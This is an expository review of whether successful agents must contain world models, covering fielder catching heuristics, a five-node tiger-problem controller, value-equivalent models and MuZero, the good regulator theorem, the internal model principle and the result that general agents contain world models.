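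According to *Paradoxical popups*, researchers generally agree that fielders do most of their running in the early phase of the catch, which models like Chapman's cover. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-author Henry Brighton take such rules as evidence that people avoid modelling a world that is too complex to model precisely. Other researchers have found signs that people do predict, for example by anticipating where a thrown tennis ball will bounce.

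Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, try to reconcile the two views. Unlike a fielder following the rule, their simulated fielder maintains a belief state about the ball and itself, using an approximate Bayes filter, and plans its movements. At every step it computes the sequence of movements with the best trade-off between catching the ball and saving effort, makes the first movement and plans again. Like a human, it runs more slowly backwards than forwards and sees the ball less precisely away from the centre of its gaze.

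When the simulated fielder started about 6 m from the landing point of a ball that flew 15 m in 3 seconds, tan α rose at a constant rate. The fielder's path also fitted three other published catching rules about as closely as human catchers' paths do. But all the rules failed when the ball went over its head. Running backwards would have been too slow, so the fielder turned away from the ball, sprinted, and then turned round to catch it. Belousov and colleagues also found that long reaction times and a predictable ball favoured a single sprint to the predicted landing point, while an unpredictable ball made the fielder look back repeatedly.

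In the paper's simulations, a planner with a belief state and a transition model runs along the same path as an agent that controls one angle. So in ordinary catches, we can't tell from the path which kind of agent a fielder is, and the agent with the simple rule loses little or nothing by having no model. The paper's title could suggest that people who seem to follow a simple rule are really planning with a model, but the simulations don't show that. Catches over the head are better evidence of prediction, because while the fielder's back is turned there is no angle to control, and the fielder has to rely on something remembered from the last glance.

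### A controller for the tiger problem

In Brooks's offices and on the baseball field, the agent can usually see what matters. In the tiger problem it can't, and a single growl is misleading 15% of the time. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent can play the game optimally without calculating any probabilities while it plays. They turn the optimal policy into a policy graph, a type of finite-state controller. Each node of the graph specifies an action, and each observation leads to another node. Starting with no information about the tiger, the agent needs only five nodes:

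| Node | Action | Next node after a growl from the left | Next node after a growl from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Listen | Left once | Right once |
| Left once | Listen | Left twice | Start |
| Right once | Listen | Start | Right twice |
| Left twice | Open the right-hand door | Start | Start |
| Right twice | Open the left-hand door | Start | Start |

With a discount factor of 0.75, this controller earns a discounted total of about 1.93 on average. An agent with a perfect Bayes filter and unlimited computing power could not earn more.

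The controller keeps a tally of the evidence that is correlated with where the tiger is, so it tracks the tiger in a thin sense, though it has no probability distribution and no way to predict a growl. One could object that its five nodes are belief states, since they correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.85, 0.15, 0.97 and 0.03 that the tiger is on the left. But the same graph is also optimal if the agent's hearing is 82% or 90% accurate, so the probabilities must come from whoever interprets the graph, as with the counter of growls.

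A more serious reply is that the designer needed a model. Kaelbling and colleagues calculated the optimal policy from T, O and the rewards, and they could not have calculated that two matching growls are enough without the 85% figure. The designer did need a model to build the agent, but whether an agent's internal state must be a world model is a question about run time. The agent does not use the model then, and the designer could have deleted it.

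Even the designer doesn't need a model. Each of the five nodes has one of three actions and, for each of the two growls, one of five successors, so there are 75⁵, or about 2.4 billion, possible controllers. A designer who knew nothing about how accurate hearing is could have a computer try many of them in the game and keep the one that earned the most. The winning graph depends on that accuracy, so the trials do put some information about the environment into the controller. But they put in only enough to select a graph, namely that hearing is accurate enough to justify opening a door after two matching growls but not after one.

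Lacking a model is a disadvantage when something changes. If the agent's hearing accuracy fell to 65%, the five-node controller would still open a door after two matching growls, and would lose 14.7 on average each time. An agent that carried T, O and a planning program could enter the new accuracy and compute a new policy. The controller can't do this, so someone would have to redesign it or search for a new one.

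### A state of what?

Baltieri and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, "reset" and "hold", in which an agent can be much smaller than a model of the environment. Suppose each reading of the environment's hidden bit is wrong with probability 0.1.

While the agent holds, each reading of 1 multiplies by 9 the odds that the bit is 1, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. After a reset, one reading of 1 gives a belief of 0.9 that the bit is 1, a second gives 0.988 and a third 0.9986. If the belief is p, the next reading under hold will be 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, so different beliefs give different predictions. Because the agent could hold indefinitely, an exact predictor needs infinitely many states.

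The controller has three, called α, β and γ. In α it resets and moves to β. In β it holds, then moves to γ if the reading is 1 and back to α if it is 0. In γ it holds once more and returns to α. When this controller is connected to the environment, only five different situations can arise:

| Controller state | Readings since the reset | Probability that the bit is 1 | Next action | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
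|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Reset | 0.5 |
| β | 1 | 0.9 | Hold | 0.82 |
| β | 0 | 0.1 | Hold | 0.18 |
| γ | 1, 1 | 0.988 | Hold | 0.89 |
| γ | 0, 1 | 0.5 | Hold | 0.5 |

Baltieri and colleagues use the example to distinguish three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions, and here it needs infinitely many states. A model of the agent predicts actions for any sequence of observations and needs three states. A model of the joint process predicts the actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together and needs five.

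The controller thus has too few states to predict even its next reading as well as possible. In β, it does the same thing whether the reading after the reset was 1 or 0. Someone who knew only that the controller was in β would put the probability that the next reading is 1 at 0.5, when the correct probability is either 0.82 or 0.18. An agent's state can therefore contain everything it needs to choose its actions and still be a poor basis for predicting what it will observe.

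Baltieri and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have to ask what a network's internal state is a state of before asking whether it is a belief state or a predictive state. If a researcher finds three clusters in a network's activations that predict all its actions, she may have found α, β and γ, which describe the agent's behaviour. If she finds five clusters that also predict the readings, she has found states of the joint process. Neither finding shows that the network could predict the results of actions it never takes.

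They also define a restricted environment model, which makes predictions only for actions the agent might take and returns a failure signal for all others. In the example, it has six states, the five in the table and one for failure. They prove that the joint model always fully determines this restricted model. It may not determine the full environment model, because the joint process contains no record of what the other actions would do.

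The reset-and-hold example has no rewards, so it shows how large a predictor must be but not that a small agent can do well. The tiger problem has the same structure with rewards added. Exact prediction there also requires infinitely many states, one for each possible excess of growls from one side. But the optimal controller opens a door whenever the excess reaches two, so it never enters the states with a larger excess.

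### Models that only have to get the reward right

Some agents do plan with a learned model, but one that needs to be accurate only about what affects reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition. Many planning methods work by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the updated value of state s is

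E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

where A is the action that π chooses, r is the reward, S′ is the next state according to the model and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about what happens. Suppose a robot vacuum drives over a bump and ends up in the kitchen or in a cupboard with equal probability. Its model predicts that it always ends up in the study, which never happens. For its present task, the kitchen is worth 10, the cupboard 0 and the study 5. The expected value is 5 either way, so the vacuum plans equally well with the false model. But on a second task where the study is worth 0 and the other two values are unchanged, the model gives an expected value of 0, while the correct value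 is still 5.

Grimm and colleagues prove the general result that adding policies and value functions leaves fewer models value equivalent to the true one, until only the true model remains. They also give an upper limit on the number of dimensions along which the remaining models can vary. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 transition probabilities that can vary independently. Requiring correct updates for 5 independent value functions under 4 independent policies leaves at most 200 dimensions, and requiring them for 10 independent functions under the same policies leaves none.

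Aiming for the true model can even be a mistake if the agent can represent only a limited class of models. Grimm and colleagues show that the model in the class that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong updates even when another model in the class gives the right ones. Kim (2026) similarly concludes in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that the best internal state for a designer to choose is the one that suits the task, which need not be the one that preserves the most information.

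The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari games. AlphaZero was given the rules of its games, while MuZero learns a model made of three networks. The first converts the current situation into a list of numbers, the latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. The third estimates a latent state's value and how promising each action is. To choose a move, MuZero searches through possible sequences of actions inside this model, concentrating on the promising ones.

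In training, MuZero runs its model through the actions of a recorded stretch of play. It compares predicted rewards with the rewards received, predicted values with later rewards and search results, and predicted action preferences with those the search produced. It never compares a latent state with the next board or screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relates a variant of this training objective to value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as a "task-relevant misspecification", correct about value even where it is wrong about observations.

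MuZero's model falls short of this aim. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 agents trained to balance a pole on a cart, 30 trained to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 trained to play the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. When the actions followed an agent's own policy, the predictions were very accurate over a few steps but less accurate over longer sequences. They were also less accurate for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later.

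He and colleagues next tested whether the models could support planning from scratch. They removed the learned preferences that direct MuZero's search towards promising actions, and replaced its value estimates with simulated play inside the model. Planning then failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but much less well than planning with the true model. When they restored the preferences, search in the learned model did somewhat better than the preferences alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but no better in Breakout. The preferences evidently keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

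MuZero's success is therefore weak evidence that it has a good world model. Jinke He and colleagues cite a study by Jessica Hamrick and others, who found that in most domains a trained MuZero played about as well from its learned action preferences alone, without search. Planning helped mainly during training, by providing better data and targets. He's team suspects that learning the model helps MuZero mostly by giving it a richer representation for estimating values and choosing actions. Their own experiments cover three fairly simple environments that are deterministic and fully visible, so they don't show how good MuZero's model of Go is.

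Grimm and colleagues' theorem suggests why all these agents need so little of a world model. Each additional policy or value function places another requirement on a model, and these agents face very few. Herbert only collects cans that it can sense. Chapman's rule works only for balls that stay in view, and the five-node controller plays one game with fixed rewards and fixed hearing. Each of He and colleagues' MuZero agents had one task, and its model was reliable mainly for the actions it usually took. An agent whose goals concern only the next step also places few requirements on a model, and *General agents need world models* proves that such an agent's behaviour need not reveal how the environment works. If someone asked Herbert to fetch a can from an office it had visited an hour earlier, it would have no information to guide it, because nothing near its sensors would indicate where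 to go.

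## Whether every good regulator is, or has, a model

Herbert and the five-node controller work without a world model, yet people often cite a theorem from 1970 as proof that this is impossible. The theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. A regulator, in this field, is anything that holds some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote that their result meant designers of regulators must make models. They also concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

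The idea is still current. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, lists papers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that rely on the theorem or on its successor in control theory. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that regulation is no evidence of consciousness, but it "grants entirely" that regulation requires an internal model and gives a thermostat as an example.

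### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, is as low as possible.

Suppose cold, mild and hot weather are equally common. A building has a heater, a cooler and a vent that draws air from a cellar where it is always 20 °C. The table gives the temperature that each response produces indoors:

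| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Cooler | Cellar vent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mild | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Hot | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

A regulator might do nothing in mild weather, run the cooler in hot weather, and toss a coin in cold weather to choose between running the heater and doing nothing. The room is then at 20 °C with probability 5/6 and at 10 °C with probability 1/6, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the regulator would do better to run the heater whenever it is cold, which brings the entropy to zero. By the same argument, an optimal regulator never chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state.

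An optimal regulator may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, such as the heater and the vent in cold weather. Conant and Ashby call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Their theorem establishes only that the simplest optimal regulators give one definite response to each state of the system. They call such a regulator a model because its response is a function of the system's state.

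But the function may be constant. A regulator that opens the vent whatever the weather always achieves 20 °C and never randomises, so it counts as a model of the weather, although it would behave identically without a thermometer. Another regulator tosses a coin to choose between the heater and the vent when it is cold, does nothing when it is mild and runs the cooler when it is hot. An observer could always tell the weather from its response, but it does not count as a model because its response to cold is random.

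Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also sees no sense in calling a constant regulator a model, and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that reveals little about models. Low entropy isn't enough for useful regulation either. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350 °F, so the temperature has low entropy but is far too hot for people.

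The theorem also implies nothing about what an agent retains over time. The regulator sees the state and responds once, so it needs no memory, and the supposed model is a pattern in its responses.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that Conant and Ashby's proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer anything about that state. A regulator that just copied the state to its output could count as a model.

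Wentworth first gives the regulator only some data about the state. From the data one can calculate a belief state, which Wentworth calls the posterior. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the same responses have the highest expected utility in both cases, and a regulator that responded differently would be distinguishing them needlessly. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior and chose its response from that alone. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proves the equivalent result for regulators that minimise entropy. Harwood also notes that such results are behavioural. They constrain only which inputs lead to which outputs, so a lookup table with the right entries would satisfy them.

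Wentworth's second change does constrain what the agent keeps. The agent receives some data, stores something, and only later learns which task it faces.

In a variant of the tiger problem, an agent hears some growls and later learns the day's penalty for opening the tiger's door. It can then open a door or walk away with nothing. Opening the other door always earns 10. If the penalty is always 100, opening a door is worthwhile only when the agent is more than 91% sure where the tiger is. An agent that has heard one growl is 85% sure, so it should walk away, just like an agent that has heard none. The store doesn't have to distinguish these two cases, and three values are enough: open the left-hand door, open the right-hand door, or walk away.

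Suppose the penalty is sometimes 20. An agent that is 85% sure then expects to gain 5.5 from opening a door, while an agent that is 50% sure expects to lose 5, so the store must distinguish these two beliefs. If the penalty can be any amount from 10 upwards, then for any two different beliefs there is some penalty at which the best action differs, so the store must distinguish all beliefs. If the store must also be as small as possible, it should keep nothing else, such as the order in which the growls came.

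In general, Wentworth shows that the store corresponds one-to-one with the posterior under four conditions:

- The agent maximises expected utility exactly.
- Data arrive in at least two rounds, and the agent has to carry information from one to the next.
- The agent stores as little information as optimal play allows.
- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one possible task has a different best response.

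The store need not contain probabilities, since the counter of growls described earlier would be enough. But how the agent should use the count now depends on how accurate its hearing is. After one growl, it should open a door if the penalty is below about 57. If its hearing were 65% accurate, that threshold would be about 19. The five-node controller, by contrast, was optimal for a range of accuracies. An agent that faces a wider range of tasks therefore needs a policy that contains more information about the environment. The recovery theorems are based on this idea, and Nayebi later proved that belief-like memory is necessary under related conditions.

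The third condition is the hardest to accept for real agents. An agent with plenty of memory could record the growls, replay them when it learns the penalty, and do just as well, but few people would call a sound recording a model of the tiger. Even when all four conditions hold, the posterior covers only what the later tasks depend on. In the example, that is the tiger's present position, so the result establishes a belief state but not a transition model.

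### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby considered regulating by reacting to errors primitive, because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred. Control engineers nevertheless rely on it. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) studied controllers that bring the error to zero and still do so after small changes in the system's parameters. They proved that such a controller needs feedback and a model of the dynamics of the outside signals it has to follow or cancel.

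Cruise control is a simple example. Let e be a car's speed minus the target speed, and suppose a hill pulls on the car with a constant force d. If u is the extra force from the engine, then

m·ė = −b·e + u + d

where m is the car's mass, b measures drag and a dot means rate of change. The obvious controller pushes in proportion to the error, so u = −k·e. The car then settles at e = d/(b + k). With b = 1, k = 4 and d = −10, it stays 2 units too slow. A larger k shrinks the error but never removes it, because without an error this controller would not push at all.

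Integral control adds a memory z, a running total of past errors:

ż = e

u = −k·e − c·z

Substituting u into the first equation and taking the rate of change of both sides gives

m·ë + (b + k)·ė + c·e = 0

The hill drops out of the equation because d is constant. The remaining equation also describes a weight on a spring with friction, which always comes to rest at zero. Chen (2015), in *Internal Model Principle and Repetitive Control*, derives the same result for a controller with a third term that responds to changes in the error. Once e is zero, the engine's force must cancel the hill's, so c·z = d. If c is 2, the memory settles at −5 and the engine supplies a force of 10.

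The controller therefore ends up with an estimate of the hill's force, stored as z. When there is no error, this estimate follows the same rule, ż = 0, as the force of a constant slope, ḋ = 0. *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2002) identifies the model as a part of the controller that can generate every signal the controller has to cancel. If the road rose and fell in regular waves, the integrator could not cancel them exactly, and the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

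This is a stored model that the controller uses, but it models only the disturbance. The controller does not contain m or b, and it works for a heavier car with more drag as long as m and b are positive. An engineer can therefore accept the principle and still build a controller with no model of the car, the engine or the effects of pressing the accelerator.

The requirement to tolerate changes is essential. A controller that measured the slope and supplied the matching force would also hold the speed exactly, with no integrator. But if the engine wore out and delivered only 95% of the commanded force, 5% of the hill's pull would not be cancelled, while integral control would still remove the whole error. Sontag instead requires that the output respond to sudden changes in the input. Sontag points out that some such condition is necessary, because a system that always outputs zero regulates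 perfectly and contains no model.

Sontag's version also applies to organisms. In a model of the bacterium *E. coli*, receptor activity returns to a normal level whenever the surrounding concentration of a chemical stays constant. The total amount of receptor rises when activity is below normal and falls when activity is above normal, so this total is an integrator, like z in the cruise control.

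Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, extends the principle to systems with any finite set of states, which makes its assumptions more prominent. One assumption is that whenever the system is on target, the controller runs on its own, so that the controller's next state depends only on its present state. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that many controllers violate this assumption. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin must keep reacting to the noise. Earlier proofs in this line of work also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. Without that second assumption, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but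 not that it models the environment alone.

For such cases, they define a model as a map μ from the states of one system onto the states of a simpler one. Letting the first system take a step and then applying μ must give the same result as applying μ and then letting the simpler system take a step. In the cruise control, once the car is on target, μ maps a complete description of the situation to z.

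Baltieri and colleagues then reverse the map. For each value of z, they collect all the situations that μ sends to it and treat that set as a belief about which situations are possible. If z is −5, the belief is that the hill's force is −10. These sets change over time as Bayesian filtering requires, except that they list possibilities without giving them probabilities. This filtering is very limited, because the beliefs for different values of z never overlap and observations don't alter them, since an error reading that is always zero provides no information. The Bayes filter for the tiger problem has neither limitation, so Baltieri and colleagues conclude that Bayesian filtering gives the more general notion of a model.

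### A theorem about having a model

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask whether an observer can interpret a regulator as having a model, rather than whether the regulator is one. Their theorem covers every good regulator, including agents that cannot see the environment's full state.

The agent is a Moore machine, which has a set of states X with a policy π and an update rule U, as before. (U needs only the state and the new observation as inputs, because the state fixes the action.) The environment is a Mealy machine, which has a set of states Y and a single rule e. This rule takes the environment's present state and the agent's action, and returns the next state y′ and an observation o. Nothing is random. When the two machines are connected, each pair (x, y) leads to a definite next pair:

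(x, y) → (U(x, o), y′), where (y′, o) = e(y, π(x))

The observer chooses a good set G of pairs that count as success. Because G contains pairs, it can describe a goal for the environment, such as a warm room, or for the agent itself, such as a safe body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a nonempty regulating set R that is forward-closed, meaning that every pair in R leads to a pair in R. If the agent and environment start in R, they stay in G forever.

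Virgo and colleagues define the agent's belief in state x as the set of environment states that occur with x in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

To count as beliefs, these sets have to change in a reasonable way. Suppose a person knows that the environment is in one of the states in B, takes action a and observes o. The person can then infer that the new state is in

update(B, a, o) = {y′ : (y′, o) = e(y, a) for some y in B}

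The belief map ψ is consistent if, for every agent state x and observation o,

update(ψ(x), π(x), o) ⊆ ψ(U(x, o))

The new belief must include every state that the evidence leaves open. It may also include states that the evidence rules out, so the agent is allowed to forget things.

The main step of the proof shows that ψ is consistent exactly when R is forward-closed. Take any x and any y in ψ(x), so (x, y) is in R. If R is forward-closed, the next pair (U(x, o), y′) is also in R, which by the definition of ψ means that y′ is in ψ(U(x, o)). Doing this for every y in ψ(x) and grouping the results by observation gives the consistency condition. Each step also works in reverse, so consistency implies that R is forward-closed.

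The goal translates in the same way. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states that count as success when the agent is in state x. Then R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x, so the observer can describe the agent as believing, in every state, that its goal is met. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute consistent beliefs of this kind to it, with a nonempty belief in at least one state. The model the observer attributes to the agent is the environment's actual rule e.

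A thermostat with two states, on and off, illustrates these beliefs. Suppose the room warms by 1 °C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C when it is off. The sensor reads "high" at 21 °C or above, "low" at 19 °C or below, and "middle" at 20 °C. A high reading turns the heater off, a low reading turns it on, and a middle reading changes nothing. The good set contains every pair with a temperature from 19 to 21 °C.

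| Heater | Temperature | Next temperature | Reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Middle | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | High | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Middle | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Low | On |

These four pairs of heater state and temperature form a loop, so they are forward-closed. The two other pairs in the good set can't belong to R, because heating at 21 °C leads to 22 °C and cooling at 19 °C leads to 18 °C. So

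ψ(on) = {19, 20} and ψ(off) = {20, 21}

If the heater is on, the belief is that the temperature will be 20 or 21 °C at the next reading. A middle reading leaves only 20, but the heater stays on and the belief is again {19, 20}, so the thermostat's state doesn't retain everything the reading implied. A high reading leaves only 21, which is in ψ(off). The belief rules out a low reading, so the condition places no restriction on that case.

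### What the observer contributes

An observer can attribute other beliefs to the same thermostat. If the observer accepts anything from 15 to 25 °C as good and chooses the largest regulating set, ψ(on) contains every whole number from 15 to 24. With the original good set but a stronger heater that adds 2 °C per step, ψ(on) = {19}, which is complete certainty. The switch and its rules are unchanged in both cases. The observer constructs ψ from the behaviour of the switch and the room together, so ψ can contain facts about the room that the switch does not contain.

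Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that, in their account, the observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. They add that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. (Savage's theorem in decision theory similarly lets an observer attribute probabilities to anyone whose preferences are consistent enough.) But only some interpretations satisfy the consistency condition, and which ones do depends on how the agent and environment behave, so the observer's choice isn't arbitrary.

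Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as their extreme case. It has one state and does nothing, yet it keeps the door open, so the theorem applies. Its single belief is the whole regulating set, which amounts to "the door is in one of the states in which it stays open". The belief is consistent because it never has to change. They call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously.

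They contrast the doorstop with a detective. The detective has three suspects, carries a list of those who could still be guilty, and arrests the last one left. The clues are reliable, so they only rule out innocent people. The regulating set pairs each list with the suspects on it, and ψ of a list is the list itself. Here the attributed belief matches what the detective knows, and it narrows as evidence comes in.

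The theorem applies equally to both, so on its own it cannot show that an agent contains a mechanism for modelling anything. A researcher who has established that a robot always stays upright learns nothing about its circuits from the fact that some ψ exists, since ψ is only a rearrangement of R. In the terms used earlier, the theorem guarantees that an observer can attribute a model, but it doesn't guarantee recovery, because the observer needs the environment's rule to construct ψ.

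Still, the particular ψ can limit which mechanisms are possible. An agent in state x takes the same action in every environment state in ψ(x), so that action has to be safe in all of them. In the thermostat's room, a one-state agent would either always heat or never heat, and the temperature would eventually go out of range either way. Any Moore machine that regulates this room therefore needs at least two states, while one is enough for the door. This conclusion about the agent's internal structure is much weaker than the claim that it contains a model.

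### When a model is more than trivial

At a minimum, the attributed belief should vary with the agent's state, as it does for the thermostat but not the doorstop. An object can, however, vary in step with its environment by accident. Thobani imagines a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws a rock far up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. The rock's radioactive decay serves as a clock. The time and the rock's location determine the height of every later wave, so one can sort the rock's states into two groups that alternate exactly as the waves do. The rock then satisfies the internal model principle's definition of a model.

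Thobani objects that the rock does not use this correspondence. In Thobani's view, a genuine model makes predictions that the system uses, and those predictions help explain why the system succeeds. A person could use the rock to predict waves, but then the prediction would be part of the person's reasoning, not the rock's.

Another of Thobani's examples is the spring in a bicycle's suspension, whose length matches the height of the ground under the wheel. The match lasts only while the ground presses on the spring, so lifting the bicycle leaves the spring with no information about the terrain. Thobani therefore suggests that a model should be able to run offline, at least to some degree. The thermostat does badly by this standard, since a sensor stuck on "middle" would leave the heater on or off indefinitely. The cruise control does better. If its error reading stuck at zero once the car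 had settled, z would stay at −5 and the engine would keep supplying the right force for as long as the slope stayed the same. The detective can reason about the case at home all night.

One could also measure how much information the regulator shares with its world. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) treats both as computer programs and says that the regulator contains a model if the world's program has a shorter description given the regulator's program. Ruffini assumes a prior that favours short programs and shows that if a regulator makes the world's output much simpler than it would otherwise be, the two programs are unlikely to have little in common. They still can, however. Unplugging a noisy radio makes its output far simpler, but the instruction "pull out the plug" contains almost no information about the radio's circuits or the broadcast. Even when the programs do share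 information, the regulator may not be able to use it to predict anything.

Wentworth's condition about varied tasks is more demanding, because it requires that what the agent stores would help with a goal other than the one it is pursuing. The detective's list would also help in deciding whom to watch or whose house to search. The thermostat's single bit is of little use except for switching the heater. The cruise control falls in between. Its stored estimate of the hill's force would help in predicting how far the car would roll with the engine off, but the prediction would also depend on the car's mass and drag, which the controller doesn't record.

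## What success at many goals implies about a predictive model

Wentworth's result about varied tasks establishes a belief state but not a transition model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with the transition model. (This is the paper whose recovery method came up earlier under its conference title, *General agents need world models*.)

### The environment, the goals and the agent

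The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state. It is also *communicating*, which means that from any state the agent has some chance of reaching any other, so no mistake is permanent. A house where a robot vacuum can fall downstairs and never get back up is not communicating.

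A basic goal names some desirable states or actions and specifies whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. If the agent misses a goal due at the next step, it fails the whole sequence. A composite goal offers several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. When the repair is difficult, finding the engineer is the better choice.

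The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its competence is defined by two numbers, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

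### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose that when a robot vacuum at the edge of a rug drives forward, it gets onto the rug with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the vacuum a choice:

- turn left now, and then get onto the rug at most k times in the next ten attempts; or
- turn right now, and then get onto it more than k times in the next ten attempts.

The environment is communicating, so the vacuum can always get back to the edge eventually. There is no time limit, so the journeys between attempts don't affect its chances. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin, and the better first move depends only on which side of k that number is more likely to fall on.

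| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal agent switches from right to left at k = 7, the median number of successes. It would switch at the same place for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741, so the switch narrows the probability to a range about 0.1 wide. The simplest estimate is 7/10. The calculation uses only the policy's first move for each k, so the observer doesn't have to watch the vacuum drive. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function.

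Theorem 1 states how accurate the estimate P̂ of a true probability P must be:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goals, not the number of attempts. Ten attempts need a depth of 21, one for the first turn and two for each attempt (reaching the edge and driving forward, then getting the right outcome). With P = 0.7 and an optimal agent, the bound at that depth is 0.145, which is looser than the interval the switch itself gives. Goals of depth 10 allow only four attempts, and the bound rises to 0.216.

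An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.2, the vacuum still has to switch at 7. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the bound at depth 21 is 0.205. Greater depth makes up for a high failure rate, as long as that rate is below 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 would require an optimal agent to handle goals of depth 4,201, and an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 to handle goals about ten times as deep.

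The method can miss rare events. If the vacuum got onto the rug less than 6.7% of the time, an optimal agent would already prefer "at most 0 successes in ten", and the observer would estimate the probability as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or high failure rates need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

The either-or goals can be much simpler than the ten-attempt goal, which is a list of 1,024 sequences of successes and failures when written out in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that composite goals with only two sequences are enough. If an optimal vacuum is offered three successes in a row or one failure, it chooses the successes, since 0.7³ is 0.343 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. If it is offered four successes in a row or one failure,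 it chooses the failure, since 0.7⁴ is 0.24. These two choices place the probability of success between 0.682 and 0.725, a narrower range than before, and they need a depth of only 9. For agents with a failure rate below one half, Cifuentes proves that the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, while the bound in Theorem 1 shrinks as 1/√n.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent never randomises, but for agents that may randomise, this version of the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. In the ten-attempt goal, the chances of the two options add up to 1, so an agent that tosses a coin to pick its first move, and then does its best, succeeds half the time. The best possible agent succeeds at most twice as often, so the coin-tosser has a failure rate of at most 0.5 on these goals, even though its choices reveal nothing about the rug.

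### Goals that end at the next step

The bound in Theorem 1 is infinite at a depth of 1. This could mean that agents with immediate goals don't need a model, or only that the proof fails for them. Theorem 2 resolves this by showing that even if an agent is optimal for every goal due at the next step, its choices are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any individual transition probability.

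An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs to know only which action is best for reaching each possible set of states. Suppose its goal is to be in the kitchen at the next step. It turns left if left leads there with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.8, and it also turns left if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

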